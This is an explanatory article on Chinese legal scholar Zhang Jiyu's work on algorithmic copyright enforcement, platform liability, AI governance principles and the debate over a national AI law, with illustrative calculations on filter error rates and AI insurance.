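# Zhang Jiyu, professor of AI and digital law at Renmin University of China

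## Who is Zhang Jiyu, and what posts has Zhang held?

Zhang Jiyu (张吉豫) is a legal scholar at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes about how the law should govern algorithms and artificial intelligence. Chinese academics call the wider field, which also covers data and online platforms, digital law (数字法学). *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law* (Zhang, 2022), written in English, discusses the software platforms use to look for copyright infringement. *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (roughly, "Establishing the concept and building the mechanisms of enabling AI governance"; Zhang, 2024), written in Chinese, proposes a broader approach to AI policy, meant to build up the capacity to develop AI safely. It appeared in *China Legal Science* (中国法学), the journal of the China Law Society, the national association for the legal profession and legal academia.

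Another scholar, Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), works on overlapping subjects, teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, and heads its institute for AI law and governance. "Professor Zhang" in an English article on Chinese AI rules could mean either of them. Here "Zhang" alone always means Zhang Jiyu.

### Renmin Law School and the Institute of Law and Technology

In the 2024 article, Zhang gave Renmin's law school and its Institute of Law and Technology (未来法治研究院, literally "institute for the future rule of law") as affiliations. The entry for the article lists no rank, office or degrees, and it doesn't show when Zhang joined Renmin.

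The same entry lists two research grants, both from 2022 programmes. One came from the Ministry of Education's major projects in philosophy and the social sciences, an ordinary source of money for a law professor. The other came from a less common source, the Ministry of Science and Technology's national programme on "new-generation artificial intelligence". That ministry was promoting AI while also helping to pay for legal research on how to govern it.

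Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)* profiles Zhang's colleague Guo Rui, an associate professor of law and researcher at the Institute whose interests include company law, financial regulation, human rights and the ethics of AI. Guo helped draft China's first white paper on AI standardization, published in 2018, and then led the drafting of a report on the ethical risks of AI, published in May 2019. Both contributed to work on technical standards, through which engineers, companies and officials agree on how to describe and test a system. Guo was also lead expert for the AI ethics research group in a working group of the Standardization Administration, the state body in charge of such standards. Guo's record shows that a lawyer at the Institute could take part in technical policy well before China had binding rules on algorithms, though one researcher cannot represent the whole Institute.

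The law school has since begun building legal technology as well as studying it. In May 2025 it inaugurated a Legal Technology and Social Governance Laboratory, according to Renmin University of China's *The Forum on Artificial Intelligence and Dispute Resolution (2025)* (2025). A Hangzhou company co-organized the event and presented an AI model for settling similar disputes in large batches, such as small financial claims and traffic accidents. A court in Jiangsu province described the system that assists its judges. Deng Jinting, a Renmin professor, showed how to turn legal rules into flowcharts that a computer can execute, and wanted law students to learn to think that way.

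Zhang's 2022 article is closely related to this work, because a platform that scans uploads for infringing material also applies a legal rule by machine, though as a private company and at a scale no court could match.

### How China makes rules for AI, and where professors come in

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three separate sessions, and a bill on a contested subject can take years. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue themselves, rank lower still. They are binding and much quicker to make than laws.

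The rule on recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a news feed or a shopping app, is a good example of the speed. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) records that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. The final text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), gives the later dates. The CAC adopted the rule at an internal meeting on 16 November, seven weeks after comments closed. The ministries in charge of industry and of policing agreed to it, as did the national market regulator, and all four bodies issued it on 31 December. It took effect on 1 March 2022, about six months after the draft came out.

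In the notes to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Graham Webster puts the growing number of agencies first among the changes from the draft. The draft left administration of the rule to the CAC, and the final version added other authorities. The rule's low rank is clear from its first two articles. Article 1 bases it on existing legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 2, it gives way wherever a law or an administrative regulation provides otherwise.

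Similarly narrow rules followed. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) lists provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, sound and video), in force from January 2023; measures on labelling AI-generated content, from September 2025; and interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, from July 2026. Zhang Linghan, writing in *China Daily* in April 2026, called the approach "small, fast and targeted" and said it kept pace with the technology while leaving room for innovation. The article also described China as moving towards a more comprehensive AI framework of higher legal rank.

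Some scholars think the piecemeal method has already done too much harm. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), an article on trustworthiness as the purpose of AI legislation, Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that China's AI norms are scattered across separate branches of law with no common aim, so some matters go unregulated while others fall under two regulators at once. Wang wants a dedicated AI law built around trust. The complaint is plausible because the rules were written service by service. An agency that writes one rule for recommendation feeds and another for synthetic media has to decide each time where one service ends and the next begins. A single statute would not remove those boundaries, but it could set duties common to all the services.

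Professors can take part in this process at several points, including the month of public comment in 2021 and regulators' consultations with chosen experts. Geopolitechs' *Professor Zhang Linghan* credits Zhang Linghan with an active part in China's AI consultations, but the newsletter's writer describes Zhang Linghan as a close friend and does not identify which provisions changed as a result. Outsiders to Chinese rule-making can compare a draft with the final text to see what changed, but they can seldom tell who was responsible for the changes.

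Commentary is easier to trace. Around the time of the algorithm rule, the Cyberspace Administration of China published *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, an essay on the legal theory behind the rule. Wang Ying, also a legal scholar at Renmin, discussed the rule's legal aspects and the problems with technology platforms it was meant to address in *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*. Such pieces explain a new rule to companies, judges and the public, and let academics argue for one reading of it before enforcement settles its meaning.

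Academics also meet officials in learned societies. When Renmin's laboratory opened in 2025, Jiang Wei unveiled the plaque with the university's vice president. Jiang heads the China Law Society's research association on cyberspace and information law and is also deputy director of an advisory committee to the Supreme People's Court.

For a law, as opposed to a departmental rule, academics sometimes go further and write a complete bill. Such a scholars' draft has no official force, but its writers hope the legislature's drafters will adopt some of its provisions, or at least its structure, when they take up the subject.

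## How did Zhang come to study algorithms and data?

Zhang seems to have come to algorithms through copyright, judging by the 2022 English article, published in a special issue of *Frontiers of Law in China*. The article's wider subject is algorithmic enforcement, the application of legal rules by software. It uses copyright as its example because, according to the abstract, software began to enforce copyright earlier than other laws, which makes copyright a useful place to observe the change.

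Copyright infringement is also hard for algorithms to judge. A computer can quickly detect footage from a film in a new video. It has much more trouble determining whether the uploader had a licence or was quoting a few seconds in a review, either of which could make the upload legal.

### From takedown notices to filters

The operator of a website where anyone can post a video cannot know in advance what users will upload. Many countries therefore give such platforms a "safe harbor", which shields them from liability for their users' infringements if they act when they learn of them. Under the usual procedure, called notice and takedown, platforms do not have to inspect uploads before they appear. The copyright owner sends the platform a notice identifying the material, the platform removes it, and the uploader may dispute the claim in a counter-notice.

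Jiao Heping (2023), in *算法私人执法对版权公共领域的侵蚀及其应对* (roughly, "The erosion of copyright's public domain by private algorithmic enforcement, and responses to it"), calls this arrangement private enforcement because a company takes the place of the public authority that would otherwise settle the dispute. Jiao writes that before the internet, infringements were few enough for public bodies to handle. Online piracy then grew beyond what their staff and budgets could handle. Platforms took over the work, first doing it by hand and later automating each step: finding the infringing copy, sending the notice, acting on it, and preventing infringement in advance. Prevention changes the procedure most, because a filter can block an upload before anyone complains about it.

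Zhang describes the same movement as a worldwide shift from safe harbor towards checking content in advance, and finds it in platforms' voluntary use of detection software, heavier liability in the courts, and new principles in legislation. The voluntary systems are the most familiar. *Algorithmic Fair Use*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes how platforms such as YouTube and Facebook rely on automated enforcement to remove illicit content and limit their liability.

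A Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington discusses a dispute it presents as China's first algorithm recommendation case. The streaming company iQIYI sued ByteDance over short, user-uploaded clips from the hit television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace* that ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, had recommended to the public. iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew, or should have known, that the clips infringed its exclusive online rights. That argument is central to safe harbor, since a company that selects and promotes a clip has a harder time claiming it didn't know about it.

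According to Homar's *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (2023), the European Union leads in regulating upload filters by law. Article 17 of its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market requires platforms to filter infringing content, and the EU has also legislated to reduce the risks of automated filtering.

These developments probably reinforce one another. Once large platforms choose to run filters, a court can more easily find that a platform without one should have known about an infringement, and a legislature can require what companies have already shown to be feasible.

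### Zhang's conditions for automated enforcement

Zhang supports algorithmic enforcement of copyright, which the abstract calls "essential and meaningful", and the abstract sets out four principles to guide it. Information should flow lawfully and efficiently. Algorithmic power, public power and private rights should balance one another. The rules should help the sharing economy and the newer gig economy to grow. Governance should follow "co-construction, co-governance and sharing", a Chinese political formula under which companies, industry bodies and citizens take part alongside the government.

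The principle of balance matters most for users, because it treats a platform's software as a form of power. When a platform removes someone's video, that person is in much the same position as someone facing an official decision, but the usual remedies against officials do not apply to a company. The principles can also conflict. Efficient circulation means putting few obstacles between an upload and its audience, while protecting copyright owners may require more. In the abstract, Zhang does not rank the four principles.

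Zhang therefore proposes a new mechanism for balancing the interests of platforms and their users, and shared governance that goes beyond imposing "filtering obligations". Zhang also wants credible certification of a work's ownership and copyright status. The article's keywords include "copyright blockchain", which suggests using a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. Disputes would go to an online collegiate panel, in which several people decide a case together, as a bench of judges does in a Chinese court.

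Certification and panels would correct different mistakes. A filter typically compares each upload with reference copies supplied by claimants. If a claimant does not own the film, the filter can match the footage perfectly and still remove it for the wrong person. Certification would help there if somebody checks the claim before it enters the ledger, because a blockchain entry can prove that a person registered a file on a certain date, but not that the person made it. Certification would not help a critic who quotes a film whose ownership nobody disputes. That critic needs someone to judge the use itself, which a panel could do.

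Other scholars put more weight on such lawful uses. *Algorithmic Fair Use* points out that unauthorized content is not necessarily illicit, because the law allows some uses without permission or payment (in American law, fair use). Jiao argues that automation restricts personal use, quotation and scientific research, and makes the right to counter-notice ineffective in practice. Jiao blames both the difficulty of judging infringement by machine and people who abuse the system for gain, and so also proposes punitive damages for malicious notices. *Alienation of Online Private Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright and Its Correction* (2024) is harsher. It describes a "wanton expansion" of private enforcement and recommends algorithm review, accountability rules, and user rights to an explanation and an appeal. Zhang shares the concern about private power but takes a more favourable view of what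 the software can do.

### A filter and a million uploads

This example, which uses invented figures and is not Zhang's, shows why appeals matter so much. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 items, of which 1% infringe copyright. A filter catches 95% of the infringing items and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones.

| | Infringing | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
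| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter sorts almost 98% of all uploads correctly, yet about 68% of its flags are wrong. Lawful uploads outnumber infringing ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among lawful uploads produces more flags than a high success rate among infringing ones. In general, the proportion of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of uploads that infringe, *s* is the share of those the filter catches, and *f* is the share of lawful uploads it wrongly flags. This proportion is sensitive to *p*. If 10% of uploads infringed, the same filter would produce 95,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones, so 84% of its flags would be right.

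If the platform removes everything the filter flags and one in ten of the wrongly flagged users appeals, 1,980 items return and 17,820 lawful items stay down, even if every appeal succeeds. Many users will not bother to appeal over a short clip. A person could instead check each flag before removal, but at five minutes each, 29,300 checks would take about 2,440 hours, or roughly 61 working weeks of 40 hours. Given that workload, Jiao's proposal to bring in human reviewers in special cases makes sense, though the platform then needs a way to identify those cases.

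The figures also show that a platform's published statistics may reveal little. The company could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy and report that users had overturned only 1,980 of its 29,300 flags, under 7%, when the real error rate among flags was ten times higher. An outsider would learn more if independent reviewers checked a random sample of flagged items.

Liability determines how the company sets the filter. If it pays for the 500 infringing items that slip through and nothing for the 19,800 mistaken flags, it has a strong incentive to make the filter stricter. A version that caught 99% of infringing uploads and flagged 5% of lawful ones would miss 100 infringing items instead of 500, but it would flag 49,500 lawful items instead of 19,800. A bare duty to filter is therefore risky, and Zhang is right to demand more. But a panel would not be enough by itself if platforms still paid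 nothing for removing too much.

### Liability for recommendations

Zhang later addressed the liability question directly in *Duty of Care of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers for Copyright Protection* (2025), written with Wang Saifei. Zhang and Wang turn from software that detects copies to software that recommends them, the kind at issue in the Toutiao case. They argue that the law should move past "technological neutrality", the idea that a provider of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for what others do with it. They propose instead a principle of "digital for good", under which platforms should help prevent infringement.

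They think that, under specific conditions, a recommendation service owes more care than notice and takedown requires. Whether it has taken enough care depends on the state of technology in its industry, the damage from infringement, the probability of infringement, the cost of preventing it, and the service's existing protective measures.

Damage, probability and cost are also the terms of a test in American negligence law, the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution costing *B* when *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The formula gives a sensible answer only if *B* includes everyone's costs. In the example above, the stricter filter prevents 400 infringements but causes 29,700 extra mistaken flags. Leaving aside the cost of the software, the filter is worth having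 only if an average infringement does more than 74 times the harm of an average mistake. A court that counted only the platform's engineering costs would find the stricter filter cheap and blame the company for not using it.

Zhang and Wang guard against this to some extent by pairing the higher duty with effective notification, an efficient appeal process and a right to request that content be restored. These safeguards reduce the harm of each mistake by limiting how long it lasts, but they don't help people who never appeal.

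Another Chinese article, *Rules for Determining Copyright Infringement of Algorithm Recommendation on Network Service Platforms*, starts from a similar position but reaches a firmer conclusion. It calls platforms "pseudo-neutral", treats algorithmic selection as active recommendation, and concludes that platforms should review and filter content to some degree, depending on the type of service, conduct and work involved. Under its approach, a platform that breaches this duty is treated as one that should have known of the infringement. Companies would have a clearer idea of what to do than under Zhang and Wang's list of factors. Court rulings based on the list are harder to predict, but it lets a judge decide that a particular filter would do more harm than good.

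### The algorithm rule of March 2022

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, finds that China's rule on recommendation algorithms began with the Communist Party's concern over online content, especially over Toutiao, whose automated news feed weakened the Party's control over which stories reached readers. Other concerns followed. In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms put couriers in danger, and within a year the outcry had led to provisions on worker scheduling. Sheehan says academics helped shape the rules, along with mid-level officials, journalists and technology companies.

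In DigiChina's translation, the resulting rule covers algorithms that generate content, personalize it, rank it, search and filter it, or dispatch work. Providers must favour "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places such as front pages and lists of trending searches. They may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or use algorithms to fake likes or manipulate rankings. Users gain the right to switch off personalized recommendations and to choose or delete the tags a service uses to profile them. Delivery platforms must protect workers' pay and rest, and online shops may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The public draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped those words.

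Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file details of their algorithms, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of starting the service. Many breaches bring a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses to correct it, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform.

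Zhang's 2022 proposals agree with the rule on sharing the work of governance. Article 5 encourages industry bodies to write standards and supervise their members, and Article 30 lets anyone report a violation. Both also address complaints, but Zhang goes further. Article 22 requires a convenient complaint channel with stated time limits and a reply, but the platform still judges its own decision. Zhang would put the dispute before a collegiate panel. The rule has nothing like Zhang's proposed certification of copyright ownership. Zhang's abstract emphasizes boosting the gig economy, while the rule focuses on protecting the people who work in it.

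Article 9 is the closest to the copyright problem. It requires providers to maintain databases of features for recognizing unlawful and harmful information, and to stop the spread of unlawful information as soon as they find it. Software that does this can make the same kind of mistake as a copyright filter, and when unlawful posts are rare, most of the posts it flags may be lawful. Providers must give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights. They must also publish its basic principles and main workings, but the rule does not require them to publish how often the algorithm errs.

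None of this shows that Zhang influenced the rule. The English article came out on 23 November 2022, nearly nine months after the rule took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2022 essay on the rule's legal theory uses the same formula of shared governance as Zhang, but its English translation names no author. The formula is common political language, so the match is weak evidence of who wrote the essay. The essay is still useful as the regulator's own account. In it, the regulator describes algorithm filing as a flexible tool for collecting information, making it public and encouraging companies to govern themselves, and concedes that the filing system needs further refinement.

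## What does Zhang argue about governing AI and about a Chinese AI law?

In the 2024 article on enabling AI governance, Zhang argues that governance should first build the capacity to develop safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese word for "enabling", 赋能, means giving someone the ability to do something. Zhang sees an urgent need for more capacity in six areas: technological innovation, risk prevention, companies' self-regulation, government regulation, public oversight and international cooperation. Only the first is about making better AI. Capacity in government regulation, for example, would include having staff who can test a model.

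The abstract gives Zhang's core principles as human-centered governance and an orientation towards development. This departs from the view that governance consists mainly of restrictions. Four more principles follow from these: AI for good, "inclusive and prudent" regulation, agility, and sustainable development. "Inclusive and prudent" is a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy that means giving a new industry room to grow while watching for serious risks. Zhang and Wang Saifei later used a principle similar to "AI for good", which they called "digital for good", to justify a heavier duty of care for recommendation services, so Zhang's emphasis on development has not meant lighter liability in every area.

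Principles this general can conflict. For example, a hospital may want to use a diagnostic model now while the regulator wants six more months of testing. A human-centered approach could support the hospital, because patients would benefit sooner, or the regulator, because the model might harm them. *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), a forum on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible, opens with the claim that safety and development form a dialectical unity, meaning roughly that each depends on the other. This gives little help to an official who has to decide about the hospital this month, though it may be true over decades.

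### Five mechanisms under law

Zhang's article proposes an institutional response to such problems, with the rule of law at the center and five mechanisms under it: combining legal with technical governance, shared governance among many parties, a "safe harbor" suited to AI development, dynamic regulation that rewards good conduct, and social protection such as AI safety insurance. Shared governance carries over from Zhang's 2022 article on copyright enforcement, and the other four mechanisms go beyond that article.

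Combining law with technology requires turning legal duties into properties that engineers can build and test. Yu Fei, a vice president of the China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar case at a Beijing symposium, according to Beijing News's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). Yu wanted principles such as safety, fairness and transparency written into code and into standards that evaluators can measure. This is difficult because fairness can be tested in more than one way. A standard for hiring software might compare how often the software selects men and women, or how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants of each sex. Software can pass one test and fail the other, so an engineer who picks the test also decides a legal question, perhaps without noticing.

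The safe harbor would probably matter most to companies. Zhang takes the term from copyright law, but the abstract does not specify which liabilities an AI safe harbor would cover. It could protect developers from regulators' fines, from copyright claims over training data, or from claims by people their systems injure, and the amount of protection would differ greatly among these.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, since nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will produce, and a small company facing unlimited claims might abandon a useful product. But the copyright safe harbor works because a platform can delete a pirated film and stop that copy from circulating. A model that gives dangerous medical advice has no single file to delete, and the same advice may come back in different words after the developer adds a filter. Removal also comes too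 late for a patient who has already followed the advice. An AI safe harbor would therefore need conditions that apply before release, such as testing and record-keeping. A regulator would have to revise these conditions as models changed, which it could do through Zhang's dynamic regulation.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, covering matters from deepfakes and false statements by chatbots to accidents involving self-driving cars. *AI治理* (2026), a Caixin column by Li Jingbing, describes fault as central to the opinion. A fault rule already gives careful companies some protection, because a developer that took reasonable care is generally not liable. With a safe harbor, companies could also know in advance how much care is enough.

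### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance could compensate victims and also reward caution. For example, a hypothetical company with a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 10 million yuan has an expected annual loss of 100,000 yuan. If a safety test that costs 30,000 yuan halves that risk, it saves 50,000 yuan in expected losses. An insurer that can verify the test can cut the premium by more than the test costs, which gives the company a reason to run it. But the insurer has no sound basis for the discount unless it can tell a good test from a bad one.

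Shared technology makes the problem worse. If 200 such companies have accidents independently of one another, their insurer can expect about two claims a year, and 60 million yuan would cover every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 200 instead build their products on the same underlying model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model that hits all of them, average claims stay at 20 million yuan a year, but the insurer owes 2 billion in a year when the fault occurs. A private insurer might refuse such business or cap its payments far below the damage, leaving the state or the victims to cover the rest.

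The safe harbor could also conflict with the insurance. Ordinary liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes. If a safe harbor frees the company from liability, its insurer owes nothing either, and the injured person bears the loss. Zhang classes the insurance as social protection (社会保障), which suggests a scheme that might pay victims whether or not a company was liable. Such a scheme would remove the conflict, but someone would have to fund it, and a flat levy on all developers would no longer reward them for being careful.

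### Should law lead?

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that law can be the main means of governing AI. In *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), Jiang (2025) observes that governments and international meetings have announced the same principles for about ten years, with slow and limited results. Jiang blames the focus on universal, centralized rules, arguing that regulators know much less about a particular use of AI than the people engaged in it, that officials have weaker incentives to govern than companies have to innovate, and that central rules take a long time to make.

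Jiang would instead have groups of willing companies and other organizations form compliance communities. Each community would have its own rules, and members would use technical means to assure one another that they are following them. Reputation, competition and the opinion of fellow engineers would motivate organizations to join. Public authorities would still deal with AI that causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values.

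This objection is strong against a detailed statute that nobody revises, but weaker against Zhang's scheme, which allows self-regulation and expects regulators to adapt. Zhang and Jiang disagree about what to rely on most in ordinary cases. Jiang's communities should work well where customers can see which companies behave badly. They should work less well where the harm falls on outsiders, such as a job applicant who never learns that software rejected the application. A company doesn't lose its reputation over a harm nobody has noticed, whereas a legal duty to keep records and explain decisions at least gives the applicant a way to start looking into the rejection.

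### Training data and copyright

The choice between encouraging developers and protecting other people is especially sharp in the training of large models. As Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025) describe in *从技术本位到利益平衡* ("From technology to the balance of interests"), developers first copy works into a dataset, which is the step copyright controls. They then start with a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random, and train it until the weights reflect patterns in the works.

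China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study, quotation and news reporting, but AI training is not on the list. A 2020 amendment added "other circumstances" provided for by laws and administrative regulations, as long as the use does not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. An AI law could create a new exception this way, but a departmental rule ranks too low to do so.

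Courts have sometimes, though cautiously, accepted uses outside the list of fair uses. In a dispute over Google's digital book search, Beijing's high court accepted that displaying fragments of a book was fair use, but held that digitizing the whole book infringed the novelist's copyright. Training an AI model also usually involves copying whole works.

Legal scholars have therefore put an exception into their own drafts. The best known is the March 2024 scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues. Its Article 24 would allow training on copyrighted data if the purpose differs from the work's original purpose and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source. They could do this for a dataset by keeping a list of what went in, though that is laborious, but they usually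 could not do it for an individual answer, because the model's weights blend the influence of an enormous number of texts.

The economic argument for an exception is that licensing on this scale cannot work. In *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (2025), Li Mingxuan, a lecturer at Renmin, makes this argument about a related set of rights, the property rights that companies claim in data. Li argues that a developer cannot buy all the permissions it needs because there are too many right holders and uses are too hard to trace. When the market fails like this, Li writes, fair use increases social welfare and generally does not damage the holders' market interests. The claim about market interests is harder to apply to copyright, because a novelist can lose sales to a machine that writes similar novels even if no license for training was ever on offer.

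Opponents emphasize this kind of harm. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* reports that a leading intellectual-property scholar thinks most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use, which challenges a position that more and more Chinese developers have adopted. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin do not reject fair use, but they object to deciding the question from the technology alone. Many scholars reason that because a model learns statistical patterns, training transforms the purpose of the original work and is therefore fair. The two reply that this argument misdescribes the technology and ignores what the developer finally does with the model. They would consider what the finished product is for, whether safeguards against infringing output reduce the harm to the market, what kind and quality of works were used, and at which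 stage of training.

In *机器学习的版权规则* ("Copyright rules for machine learning"), Li An proposes rules that are easier to apply. They would treat three products trained on the same novels differently. Li An would probably class training a tool that only sorts documents by language as "non-expressive", and so not a use of the works in the copyright sense. Training a general writing assistant, which learns from the common stock of expression, would be fair use, except for works whose owners had reserved their rights. Training a product that imitates one living novelist would require that novelist's permission. Scientific research would be exempt, and developers would have to disclose copyright information about their training data.

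Article 24's tests of purpose and harm might lead to similar results, but a judge would have to decide case by case. The hard part of Li An's scheme is separating the second product from the third, because a general assistant can imitate a particular novelist if a user asks. A rule based only on the developer's aim would not cover this. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin deal with it better by considering safeguards on output.

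Zhang's enabling framework suggests a safe harbor rather than fair use, but it does not settle the dispute, since the abstract of the 2024 article does not mention copyright. Fair use makes the copying lawful from the start, whereas a safe harbor would protect a developer only while it met certain conditions, such as honoring owners' objections and blocking output that reproduces their works. A safe harbor fits Zhang's preference for rules that reward good conduct. It would also be less secure for developers, who could find out years after training a model that they had failed to meet a condition.

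The Supreme People's Court has meanwhile strengthened protection for dataset holders. As People's Daily Online's *"说法"特别策划* (2026) explains, the September opinion tells courts to protect data that AI developers have lawfully collected, generated, bought or licensed. Datasets that qualify as compilations also get copyright protection. The article gives the example of a company that spent almost three years building a collection of speech recordings, then found that registered users of another company's website could download part of it. The protection depends on lawful acquisition, so it does not establish that a developer may copy novels without permission. The protection may even add to the problem Li Mingxuan described, by giving future developers more right holders to ask.

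### Zhang and the scholars' drafts

Zhang Jiyu was not one of the drafters of the March 2024 text. The English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists seven, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Jiyu is also not among the 30 people listed as creators of version 3.0 (June 2025) of the Model AI Law, the other prominent draft. The eight contributors to the 2024 forum on the need for an AI law included leading figures from both drafting groups, but not Zhang Jiyu.

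The drafts differ in emphasis. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the Model AI Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as a comprehensive framework with a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for foundation models (large models on which other products depend) and licenses for high-risk activities. The China University of Political Science and Law draft grades duties by risk and places tighter controls on advanced systems. Licensing blocks a product until officials approve it, while Zhang's mechanisms mostly work through incentives and adjustment. A law could combine the two by requiring licenses for a few dangerous uses and relying on incentives elsewhere.

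Lin Huanmin (2024) addresses the statute directly in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), published in the same issue of *China Legal Science* as Zhang's article. Lin proposes an AI law with an elastic framework of rights and duties, because the same values rank differently in different uses of AI. Regulators would then adjust their requirements based on the results of experiments, including "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules. Zhang's agile regulation is similar, but Lin explains more about how a statute could allow it.

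### A law soon, or later?

China still had no official draft of a general AI law in late 2026. According to Legal 500, the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. The plans do not commit the legislature to a date.

Pressure to speed up AI legislation has grown. In December 2025 the government adviser Shi Jianzhong called for progress on it in *Legal Daily*, the Communist Party's official legal newspaper. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) says his article rekindled debate over how to regulate AI. By July 2026 a headline on the state-run portal China.com.cn, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), said China had proposed speeding up legislation for AI's healthy development. In September Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, urged faster work on a basic AI law, arguing that AI now acts in the world as well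 as processing information, as Chen reports in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). Li wanted rules on the identity of AI agents, what they may do, and how people record and control their actions.

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes on digital law and legislation jointly issued version 1.0 of their own expert draft in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that the draft protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Those complaints help explain why a general law can appeal to businesses as well as their critics. At the November symposium, Yu Fei likewise argued that systematic legislation would spare companies the cost of scattered rules and inconsistent standards.

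The main argument for waiting is that AI changes quickly. A statute written around chatbots in 2023 might have barely covered the agents that worried Li Shuguang three years later, and the legislature would have been slow to amend it. Phased legislation is a middle course, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) discuss along with regulatory experiments. Pan Weijiang, dean of law at Beihang University, supports legislation but told the Beijing symposium that it is too early to make AI a legal subject with duties of its own. Pan would treat AI as an object for now and base legislation on product liability and grades of risk.

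Zhang belongs in this middle ground, closer to those who want legislation. The 2024 abstract puts law at the center of governance, which sets Zhang apart from Jiang, but it does not call for a single comprehensive statute or give a timetable. Much of the program could begin without such a statute, because ministries can already write technical standards, consult companies and revise their own rules. The safe harbor would need legislation, because a ministry cannot cancel liability that the Civil Code or the Copyright Law imposes. Compulsory insurance for developers would probably also need a firmer legal basis than a departmental rule. Both could come through a general AI law or through shorter amendments to existing laws.
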